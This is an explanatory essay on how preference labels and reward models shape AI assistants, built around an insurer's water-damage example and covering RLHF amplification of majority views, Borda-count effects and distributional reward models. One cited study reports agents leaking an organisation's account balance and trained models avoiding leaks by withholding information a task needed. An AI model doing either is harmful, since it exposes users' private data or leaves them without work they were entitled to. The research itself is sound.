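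For an insurer, the level of the threshold matters less than whose standard it reflects. An outside annotator's standard for an acceptable answer probably rises as the chatbots they use at home improve, whereas the insurer's should change when the insurer changes its mind. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge some of the same pairs in every period and correcting for any shift. When they estimated the shift from other models' pairs, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An insurer could do something similar by showing its handlers the same fifty old pairs every quarter.

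Even when labellers can reject both answers, developers may discard those rejections. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia. Three to five annotators judged each pair and could mark that neither response was valid. The researchers removed every pair that received any such mark. This makes sense for learning a clean ranking, but an insurer would need the removed pairs to teach its assistant when to escalate.

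The insurer could instead make escalation one of the competing answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this with legal questions, ranking a refusal to answer above any attempt when the documents supplied with a question don't contain the answer, and below an attempt when they do. For the insurer, "I'll pass you to a handler" would compete with A and B, and an answer would be good enough to send only if it beat the referral. But the labellers would have to know when this company wants a referral, so the insurer would again need insiders or close instruction.

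Absolute ratings, such as a mark out of ten, also carry information that a choice between two answers leaves out. In *AIR* (2025), a model learned more from pairs of good answers scoring 9 and 7 than from pairs of poor ones scoring 3 and 1, although the gap was the same. But one person may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5, and ratings can drift just as "both bad" votes do.

Ratings and choices also tend to miss how much a mistake matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone who knows the policy prefers an answer without a false promise of cover, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method using only choices can always find the model its developer would most want, because choices don't show which improvements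 are worth more. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, which made labelling 6–10% slower. In a small test where people could also say which of two whole models they preferred, training with these amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% with choices alone. The amounts would help an insurer weigh a false promise against a spelling mistake, but they don't supply a threshold, because each one still measures the difference between two answers and b(x) cancels again.

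### One label, many rules

The handler's choice of B on water damage fits several rules. Perhaps the assistant should never confirm cover, or should not confirm it while a deciding fact is missing. Perhaps it should always quote the policy, or sound less chatty.

The differences appear when a customer asks whether the policy covers a bicycle stolen from a locked shed, and the policy lists that bicycle and covers such thefts. The assistant should still refer the customer to a handler if the rule is "never confirm cover", but it can say yes if the rule is "don't confirm while a deciding fact is missing". A reward model trained only on the water-damage label has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

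A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so each label can at best halve the list of rules that remain possible. Distinguishing eight rules takes at least three labels, and distinguishing a thousand takes at least ten. These minimums assume that each pair splits the remaining rules evenly. If every pair compares a chatty answer that confirms cover with a dry one that quotes the policy and refers the customer, all the rules above predict the same choice every time, so ten thousand such labels eliminate no more of them than one does.

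When the labels don't show why an answer was chosen, a model may fall back on leanings it already has. Ghate and colleagues tested six models on pairs in which one answer matched a user's values and the other matched the user's taste in style, without telling the models which mattered more. All six tended to favour the answer that matched the user's taste in style. An insurer's reward model could likewise learn that B won because it sounded formal.

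In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected reasons along with choices. They studied AI agents that read a user's emails and files and then write a message on the user's behalf. In one scenario, a community organisation wants to request a $12,500 grant for a health fair, using budget figures from its bank records. The funder needs only the budget, but a draft by GPT-5.5 also disclosed the organisation's current account balance.

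The researchers recruited 599 annotators through Prolific, an online research platform, and collected 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs of messages. Annotators flagged whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. They also chose the better message and explained their judgment in their own words. They agreed on the better message 78.1% of the time and on leaks 78.4%, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.56. On omissions they agreed 75.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Omissions were rare, so annotators would often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. The annotators also hadn't seen the emails and files that the agent had read, so they noticed a missing fact mainly when the other message included it.

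Tamber and colleagues then used the annotations to train small open models in two ways. In the first, they gave a language model the annotated pair for each training scenario, including the flags and explanations, and had it judge new messages for the same scenario. In the second, they trained a reward model on the preferences and leak flags, then used it to judge new messages without giving it any annotations. The table gives the percentage of test messages that leaked, omitted something needed, or did neither and counted as clean.

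| Model | Reward used in training | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained reward model | 35.1% | 60.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Annotations in view | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Annotations in view | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
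| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Annotations in view | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

All three models produced the most clean messages when the annotations were kept in view, although they still scored far below GPT-5.5's 63.2%. The reward models correctly predicted people's preferences on 77% to 83% of unseen pairs, but the assistants trained with them avoided leaks partly by withholding useful information. The researchers had left the omission flags out of the reward models' training because there were too few, so the reward models probably gave only a light penalty to messages that said too little.

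This is good evidence that a preference label omits something useful, but it does not show how much the written reasons contributed on their own. The judge that saw annotations had the explanations, the omission flags and notes on the scenario it was judging, while the trained reward model had none of these. The judges that scored the final test also read human annotations, which may have favoured assistants trained in a similar way. Still, when the researchers used the same untrained judge without annotations, training made the assistants worse, so the annotations must have supplied most of the useful signal.

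For the insurer, a handler's note that "we can't tell a burst pipe from a slow leak until we've asked" would do much to settle the bicycle case. The company would need such notes for every question it used in training. They would have to come from people who know the company's reasons, because a contractor could explain only why they themselves preferred B.

### When comparisons can reveal a rule

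Written reasons may be unnecessary if the comparisons are numerous and well chosen. With eight possible rules, three comparisons that each eliminate half of the remaining rules would leave only one.

Pitis and colleagues provide the best support for this. They created five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to infer each profile from a sample of the choices, and their reward model used the inferred profile to predict the user's other choices. Average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices and 76.2% with one inferred from 32. The true profile gave 80.3%, so 32 choices recovered about 85% of its benefit. For one user, however, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%. The users were also simulated, each from one fixed description, and a claims department is unlikely to be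 as consistent.

The cases have to distinguish between the possible reasons for a choice. The insurer would need pairs that compare a warm referral with a cold one, and similar questions with and without a missing fact. Software can help choose which pairs to label. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), selecting pairs with an algorithm produced better reward models than selecting them at random, but the algorithm could select only from pairs already in its pool. If no pair involves a customer in danger, the labels cannot show that the company makes an exception for danger.

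The labellers have to apply the same rule. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) assumes that the example comparisons used to adjust a reward model all follow one criterion. If one handler never confirms cover and another confirms it once the facts are known, they will label the bicycle pair differently, and eliminating rules one label at a time may discard the right one. Even consistent labels from outside annotators could reveal only the annotators' own rule. Recording how long each choice takes may add information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically that response times can identify preferences that choices alone leave undetermined.

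The model must also learn from which answer won, and this can fail even with good labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested reward models that read a user's past comparisons before judging a new pair. They swapped the winners and losers in those comparisons, as if the user had the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The comparisons had greatly improved the models' accuracy in training, so the models were using them, but perhaps for clues such as the topics a user asked about. Updating a small set of the model's weights from each comparison worked better than earlier methods, by up to 5.85 percentage points. An insurer could run the same check by reversing its handlers' labels and seeing whether the predictions reverse too.

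To build the bicycle pair, a person must already suspect that missing facts are what matter to the company, and a handler who suspects this could write it in a sentence. Comparisons are more useful where handlers choose consistently but cannot explain why. The insurer can then change one detail of a case at a time and find out which change alters their choice.

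## What averaging does when annotators disagree

A model can learn fairly easily from a claims handler who always applies the same rule, but most preference datasets pool labels from many people, who often disagree. Suppose 100 annotators compare the insurer's two answers on water damage, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. The minority's view can disappear when the developer takes a majority vote, when the reward model fits a single score to each answer, or when further training pushes the assistant towards the higher score.

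### From a 70–30 split to near certainty

Developers who collect several labels for the same pair often keep only the majority label. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects do this deliberately, treating dissent as noise. The survey applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. If all 100 annotators voted on the one pair, the dataset would record a win for A, as if nobody had chosen B. Smaller panels exaggerate the majority less. If 70% of annotators favour A and the developer asks three of them about each of many similar questions, A wins on 78% of the questions. With eleven annotators per question, it wins on 92%. The reward model is trained only on these majority labels, which don't record the original 70% split.

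Now suppose the developer keeps every label. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest where the predicted split matches the real one:

sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

The size of the minority survives this step. Anyone who puts 0.85 back into the sigmoid gets 70% again.

RLHF then multiplies the starting model's odds by e^(gap/β), or (7/3)^(1/β) here, where β is again the weight of the penalty on drift. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, a β of 1 keeps the odds at 7 to 3, while a β of 0.1 gives about 4,800 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the annotators' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. With the same starting model, even a 51–49 split among annotators gives A 60%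 of the time at a β of 0.1 and 98% at 0.01.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the minority preference can vanish even when the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse. The starting model also affects the result. If it wrote A only 1% of the time, training with a β of 1 would raise that to only about 2%, even though 70% of annotators prefer A. Both teams propose training methods that stay closer to the annotators' proportions.

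Whether those proportions are desirable depends on the question. Slocum and colleagues use the example of a model asked for the best way to reduce income inequality, where it may be right to reflect the spread of opinion. An insurer wants training to settle on one answer, rather than produce a model that tells 70% of customers they are covered and 30% to ask a handler. The harm comes when training settles on the wrong answer.

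### Five insiders in every hundred labels

Suppose the insurer adds some of its own staff to the labelling pool. Outside annotators supply 95% of the labels, and 80% of them prefer A. Insiders supply the other 5%, and all of them prefer B. The share of labels for A is then

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76

The insiders' labels lower A's share from 80% to 76%. The gap in scores falls from 1.39 to 1.15, and at a β of 0.1 the assistant still favours A by about 100,000 to one. If the insurer collected five labels on each of many such questions and kept only the majority choice, A would win on 91% of them.

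Buying more labels from the same mix of annotators doesn't help the insurer, because it only gives a more precise measure of what that mix of people thinks. The measured share would usually fall within about 2.6 points of 76% with 1,000 labels, and within about 0.3 points with 100,000.

To put B ahead, insiders would have to supply more than 37.5% of the labels. The developer could instead give insiders' labels more weight, but each would have to count for more than 11 outside labels. Weighting requires a record of who made each label. An insurer with that record could also train on its insiders' labels alone, if it had enough of them.

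These figures depend on the outsiders leaning the same way. Suppose that on another question they have no idea and split evenly. A's share is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, so the insiders' preference for B decides the result. More labels do help here, since B would come out ahead only about 84% of the time with 400 labels but almost always with 10,000. The gap in scores is just 0.10, but with a β of 0.01 it produces odds of about 22,000 to one. A few people who know the answer can therefore determine the result, as long as everyone else's mistakes cancel out. On water damage they don't, because A looks better to most people who can't see the insurer's reasons.

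### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With only two answers, a reward model can reproduce any split. With three or more it may have to compromise, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the compromise is. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but does not appear in the data the reward model sees. An annotator's identity is hidden context, and so is the aim they had in mind or the day on which they were working. Let p(a, b) be the probability that answer a beats answer b, averaged over all this hidden context. The Borda count of an answer is its average win rate:

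Borda(a) = average of p(a, b) over the rival answers b

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the eighteenth century. According to the theorem, Bradley-Terry training scores one answer above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. This assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

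Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raise the score of one answer slightly and leave the others alone. The loss then changes in proportion to

predicted average win rate − actual average win rate

At the minimum loss, every answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise raising a score that predicts too few wins, or lowering one that predicts too many, would reduce the loss further. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same field, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results.

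Suppose the water-damage question has a third answer, C, which only tells the customer to phone the claims line. A 55% majority of annotators like a full reply and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% are more cautious and rank them B, C, A. A then beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C every time.

Borda(A) = (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55

Borda(B) = (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725

Borda(C) = (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225

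B comes top, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C. The scores that minimise the loss are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C, and they lead to these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators' actual choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The prediction is wrong in every row, but the averages are right. In both columns, A wins 55% of its comparisons on average and B wins 72.5%.

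If the developer drops C from the data, the order reverses and A beats B by 55 to 45, even though no annotator has changed their mind about either answer. With a β of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the assistant is about 200 times as likely to give B as A when the data include C, and about 7 times as likely to give A as B when they don't.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also changes the winner. Many developers would consider this step routine cleaning, but it can decide which answer the insurer's customers receive. If the developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, A comes top because it wins both of its head-to-head contests. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

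Having C in the data helps the insurer, which wants B, but adding another answer could undo that benefit. Language models often produce many versions of the same reply, and Halpern and colleagues describe how near-duplicates can distort the scores. Suppose the pool gains a sloppier copy of A, which everyone ranks just below the original. A's Borda count then rises to 0.70, while B's falls to 0.63 because the 55% who like a full reply prefer even the sloppy copy to B.

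Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. With the original three answers, the 55% could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, because B's count would fall to 0.45 while A's would be 0.55. Hired contractors have little reason to do this, but an insurer's sales and legal departments might if each knew that its labels would shape what the assistant tells customers.

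Sometimes there is no majority ranking. Suppose three equally senior handlers rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every answer has a Borda count of 0.5, so the reward model scores them all equally and the trained assistant keeps whatever tendencies it had before. The handlers would do better to discuss the case.

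Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on a toy problem whose options were numbers between 0 and 1. Each number below 0.8 was worth its own value, and each number from 0.8 upwards was worth either double its value or nothing, with equal chances. On average, larger numbers were still worth more, but an option just under 0.8 won about 89% of its comparisons, while one at 0.8 won about 45%. The scores from ordinary preference training closely followed these win rates rather than the average values.

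A working reward model meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. It is trained on only a few of the possible pairs, and it uses the same internal weights to score every answer, so correcting one score disturbs others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, even the best fit of a simple reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to the direction in which averaging pushes the ranking, but it doesn't guarantee the order of any particular pair.

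### How much the average person can lose

Win rates, like the choices they are calculated from, don't measure how much is at stake. Suppose nine in ten customers who ask about water damage have a burst pipe, which the policy covers, and the tenth has a slow leak, which it doesn't. Answer A saves each of the nine a phone call worth £10, but misleads the tenth into spending £1,000 on repairs that the insurer won't pay for. If these customers voted knowing their own outcomes, A would win by nine to one, even though it would cost them an average of £91 each.

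Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers prove that no method can always use such votes to rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited labels. Preference training does recover this ranking when hidden context acts as random noise that affects every answer in the same way, but a student's income does not affect the value of grant information in that way.

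How bad can the result be? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by what they call distortion. This is the highest average benefit that any model could have achieved, divided by the average benefit from the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of what was possible. The researchers put the value of an answer to each person on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that people choose more reliably when they have more at stake:

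P(a person chooses x over y) = sigmoid(s × (value of x − value of y))

Here s measures how closely choices follow values, and has nothing to do with the β above. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, s is ln(99), or about 4.6. When each person labels a single pair, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

once there are many possible answers. For an s of 4.6, that is about 2.34.

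The proof uses an example with one very good answer among many mediocre ones. Suppose the good answer is worth 1 to about 19% of people and nothing to the other 81%, while each mediocre answer is worth nothing to the 19% and 0.1 to the 81%. The good answer then has an average value of about 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others, yet all the comparisons come out about even. The people who favour the good answer have a preference ten times as strong, but their choices are only about four times as far from a coin toss, and they are outnumbered about four to one. The researchers can adjust the group sizes so that every label is exactly a coin toss, and then another million labels would not reveal the good answer.

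RLHF has a worse guarantee than this. If nothing limits how far the assistant can move from its starting point, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda count. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is at most twice the figure above, or about 4.7, improving on an earlier bound by Gölz and colleagues. That guarantees people only 21% of the best possible average.

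With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which nearly all the comparisons involve an answer, C, that the assistant hardly ever writes. The reward model learns how two other answers, A and B, each fare against C, but has very little data comparing A with B. If a tiny minority loves B, B can beat C slightly more often than A does, even though A is worth far more to people on average. B then gets the higher score, and because the assistant can't move far enough to write C, training moves it from A to B. A vendor might create a similar mismatch by comparing every new reply with one old standard reply. Comparing answers the assistant actually writes is an obvious precaution, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how much it would improve the guarantee.

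These figures all describe worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) examines a more ordinary case, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. It tests Nash learning, which works directly from the comparisons instead of turning them into scores, and has the best worst-case guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. Nash learning's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.08 for a new method that could serve people different coffees according to traits such as age and coffee expertise. Learning one policy for everybody raised average satisfaction compared with serving the four coffees equally often, but it left several groups less satisfied.

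Distortion matters mainly when the insurer uses labels as evidence of what its customers want. If the insurer wants the labels to express its own judgment, even a method with no distortion would have the wrong objective, because it would maximise the average benefit to the annotators.

### When an organisation should want averaging

Suppose the labellers are claims handlers who would all choose B on reflection, but who work in a hurry and pick the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Their labels split 80 to 20 in favour of B. Training at a low β makes the assistant choose B almost every time, so it makes far fewer mistakes than the handlers did. Slocum and colleagues compare this benefit to a majority vote, and suggest that noisy labels may be one reason their own models got worse when they preserved too much of the disagreement.

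An 80–20 split looks the same in the data whether the 20% were careless or were the only people who had read the policy. The insurer has to find out which before it averages. If everyone is applying the same standard and their mistakes are unrelated, averaging is close to ideal, and extra labels are worth paying for. The case for averaging is much weaker if the minority knows something the majority doesn't, or if the majority's mistakes have a common cause, such as a liking for confident answers.

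An organisation may also want averaging where people differ in taste. In the three-answer example, B won partly because nobody ranked it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that divide people. This suits an insurer's assistant, which has to speak to every customer in much the same tone. The Borda count also limits the influence of people with extreme views, because it gives strong feelings less weight than an average of benefits would. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

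The Borda count also compares well with some simpler rules. Alipour and Goyal show that choosing the answer with the most first-place votes can have far higher distortion, because similar answers split their supporters' votes. The Borda count's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of answers grows.

Critics of the Borda count usually complain that it rewards blandness, which would be a serious fault for some organisations. A journal that wants to publish daring work might have to choose between a daring paper (A), a sound but dull one (B) and a weak one (C). If 55% of its reviewers rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, the numbers are the same as before and the dull paper wins. An investment fund could have the same problem, because if nobody on its committee objects to an investment, other funds have probably thought of it too.

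## Why annotators disagree, and reward models that record it

To find out whether outvoted annotators were careless or knew something the majority didn't, the insurer has to keep the individual votes and ask why people cast them. Few public datasets allow this, because most have one annotator per pair or publish a single combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two large datasets and looked at why annotators disagreed.

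### What annotators disagree about

One of the datasets, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, saying which answer they preferred, if either, and whether it was significantly or slightly better. The other, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

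Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's main release had excluded the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw more agreement than the annotators had shown.

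The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other starts acting as one | 20% | 22% |
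| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
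| Refusal for lack of ability | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two answers that name different algorithms for the same mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

Errors played a part in only a minority of the disagreements. More than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or how to read an unclear request, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not carelessness. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately with one another about them (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58).

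Some disagreement also arises because people change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. If an insurer's handlers split 60–40, some of them might therefore change sides if asked again the following week.

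Removing a few unreliable annotators probably wouldn't fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each person's ratings of harmful content varied within a theme with a random baseline for that person. Most people were more consistent than their baseline, but they ranged smoothly from steady to erratic, with no separate cluster of unreliable annotators to remove.

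### Confident scores for divided votes

If annotators disagree mostly because they want different things, a reward model should be less confident on the pairs they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every vote, then running them on at least 500 unseen pairs. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

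| Annotators' votes on the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

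On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident when annotators were split than when they agreed. It was most confident when some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others the other. HelpSteer2's models were only three or four points less confident on divided pairs.

Training on every vote made the models less confident about everything and hardly better at distinguishing pairs that divide people from pairs that don't. The test pairs were new, and the models had evidently not learned to recognise the divisive sort. In the earlier 70–30 example, Bradley-Terry training on all the labels could reproduce the split exactly because the pair was in the training data and had plenty of votes.

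AI judges have the same weakness. A language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 73.1% of the pairs that annotators agreed on. In a separate test with ambiguous requests, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. An insurer may well want its assistant to ask whether a pipe burst or has been leaking for months, but a judge with this leaning would give that question a lower score.

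### Scores with a spread

A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by bringing the two answers' scores closer together. A small gap might mean that hardly anybody cares which answer they get, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one answer and half the other.

Distributional reward models separate these cases by giving each answer a range of scores. Zhang and colleagues built one for MultiPref that predicts a bell curve for each answer. The mean represents how good people think the answer is on average, and the standard deviation represents how much their opinions differ. To train the model, they convert the difference between two answers' scores into a vote. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference.

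Suppose answer A scores 0.2 higher than answer B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 73% of annotators would call the pair a tie and almost none would significantly prefer either answer. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that only 20% would call it a tie, while 26% would significantly prefer A and 20% would significantly prefer B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares are close to the recorded ones.

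The researchers measured how well each model spotted divisive pairs using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model will rate a pair that divided annotators as more divisive than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers took a small gap as its sign of disagreement. The bell-curve model scored 0.615 and was just as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each of the five ratings scored 0.648, compared with 0.482 for the ordinary model.

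These are real gains, but a model that scores 0.615 still puts the two pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten. An insurer could use such a model to decide which cases a handler should look at first, but couldn't rely on it to catch any particular case.

If annotators only say which answer is better, the spread is also hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the usual formula for bell-curve scores:

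P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability, much as the sigmoid does. If every mean and every spread doubles, the fraction stays the same and so do all the predicted choices. The labels therefore can't show the absolute size of the spread.

They propose asking two further questions about each answer, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The two thresholds can be set at 0 and 1. If 84% of handlers then call an answer acceptable and 16% call it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is 0.5. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is 1. The insurer would also get a threshold for whether an answer is fit to send, which comparisons alone could not supply.

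Fang and colleagues compared four kinds of reward model on datasets with split votes. In the MultiPref test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7% on a standard benchmark when trained on vote shares and 75.9% when trained on majority labels. The plain bell-curve model scored 73.2%, and three versions with the extra marks scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on a second benchmark, the model trained on vote shares scored 59.3%, higher than one of the versions with extra marks (58.2%). The extra marks came from another reward model or from AI judges, so they may have helped mainly by passing on what those models had already learned about good answers.

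Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object to representing ratings with a bell curve, because it has only one peak. If half the insurer's handlers give an answer 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, the curve centres on 3, which nobody chose. In HelpSteer2, 28.2% of the answers got helpfulness ratings that fell into separate clusters.

Their model uses the technique behind many image generators, starting from random noise and refining it in steps until it becomes a score. Repeating this 32 times for the same answer gives 32 scores, which can form more than one cluster. Across several benchmarks the model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model with the same training data and underlying language model. But URM, which represents the spread of scores as a bell curve, averaged 66.1, so allowing other shapes did little for accuracy.

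Separate clusters in the model's scores are a weak sign that annotators disagreed. They appeared for 63.2% of the answers that had received both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of the answers whose ratings were at most a point apart.

Most existing datasets have only one vote per pair, which gives a model no direct evidence of spread. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled the gap by having a language model vote ten times on each pair. They converted the votes into a margin m, which is 1 if the votes are unanimous, 0.6 if they split eight to two and 0 if they split evenly, and changed the loss to

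−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A unanimous pair now needs a wider gap between its two scores than a contested pair does to reach the same loss. On requests with several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of how a group would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On requests with one correct answer, it stayed at about 0.80. This is an easy fix for a general chatbot, but the insurer would learn little from a language model's simulated votes about where its own handlers disagree.

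### Juries, groups and sets of models

A spread shows how much people disagree but not who is on which side. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argued that developers need to know who disagrees and why. They worked on detecting toxic online comments, before chat assistants became widespread. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women. The system repeatedly fills the seats with annotators who fit and predicts their votes. It averages the votes within each jury, then reports the median across juries and who dissented.

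When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. An insurer could do the same, giving six seats to claims handlers, three to lawyers and three to complaints staff, then see how the result changes if the lawyers get more seats. It would have to decide openly whose judgment counts, whereas averaging the labels unintentionally gives the most weight to whoever produced the most.

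Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals because members of a group often differ. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports, for example, that the two screened experts who judged each pair in MultiPref gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Jury learning also needs a record of who gave each label. Jha tried to compare groups of annotators in four datasets and could do so in only two. HelpSteer2's standard release did not identify its annotators, and another dataset never had two people judge the same item.

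*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) takes a coarser approach and trains one reward model per group. An algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting each group's reward model, so nobody has to define the groups beforehand. The method then trains the assistant to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. The paper illustrates the failure of ordinary RLHF that motivated this method with a test on film reviews, in which most of the simulated labellers wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. An assistant trained on a single reward model wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short.

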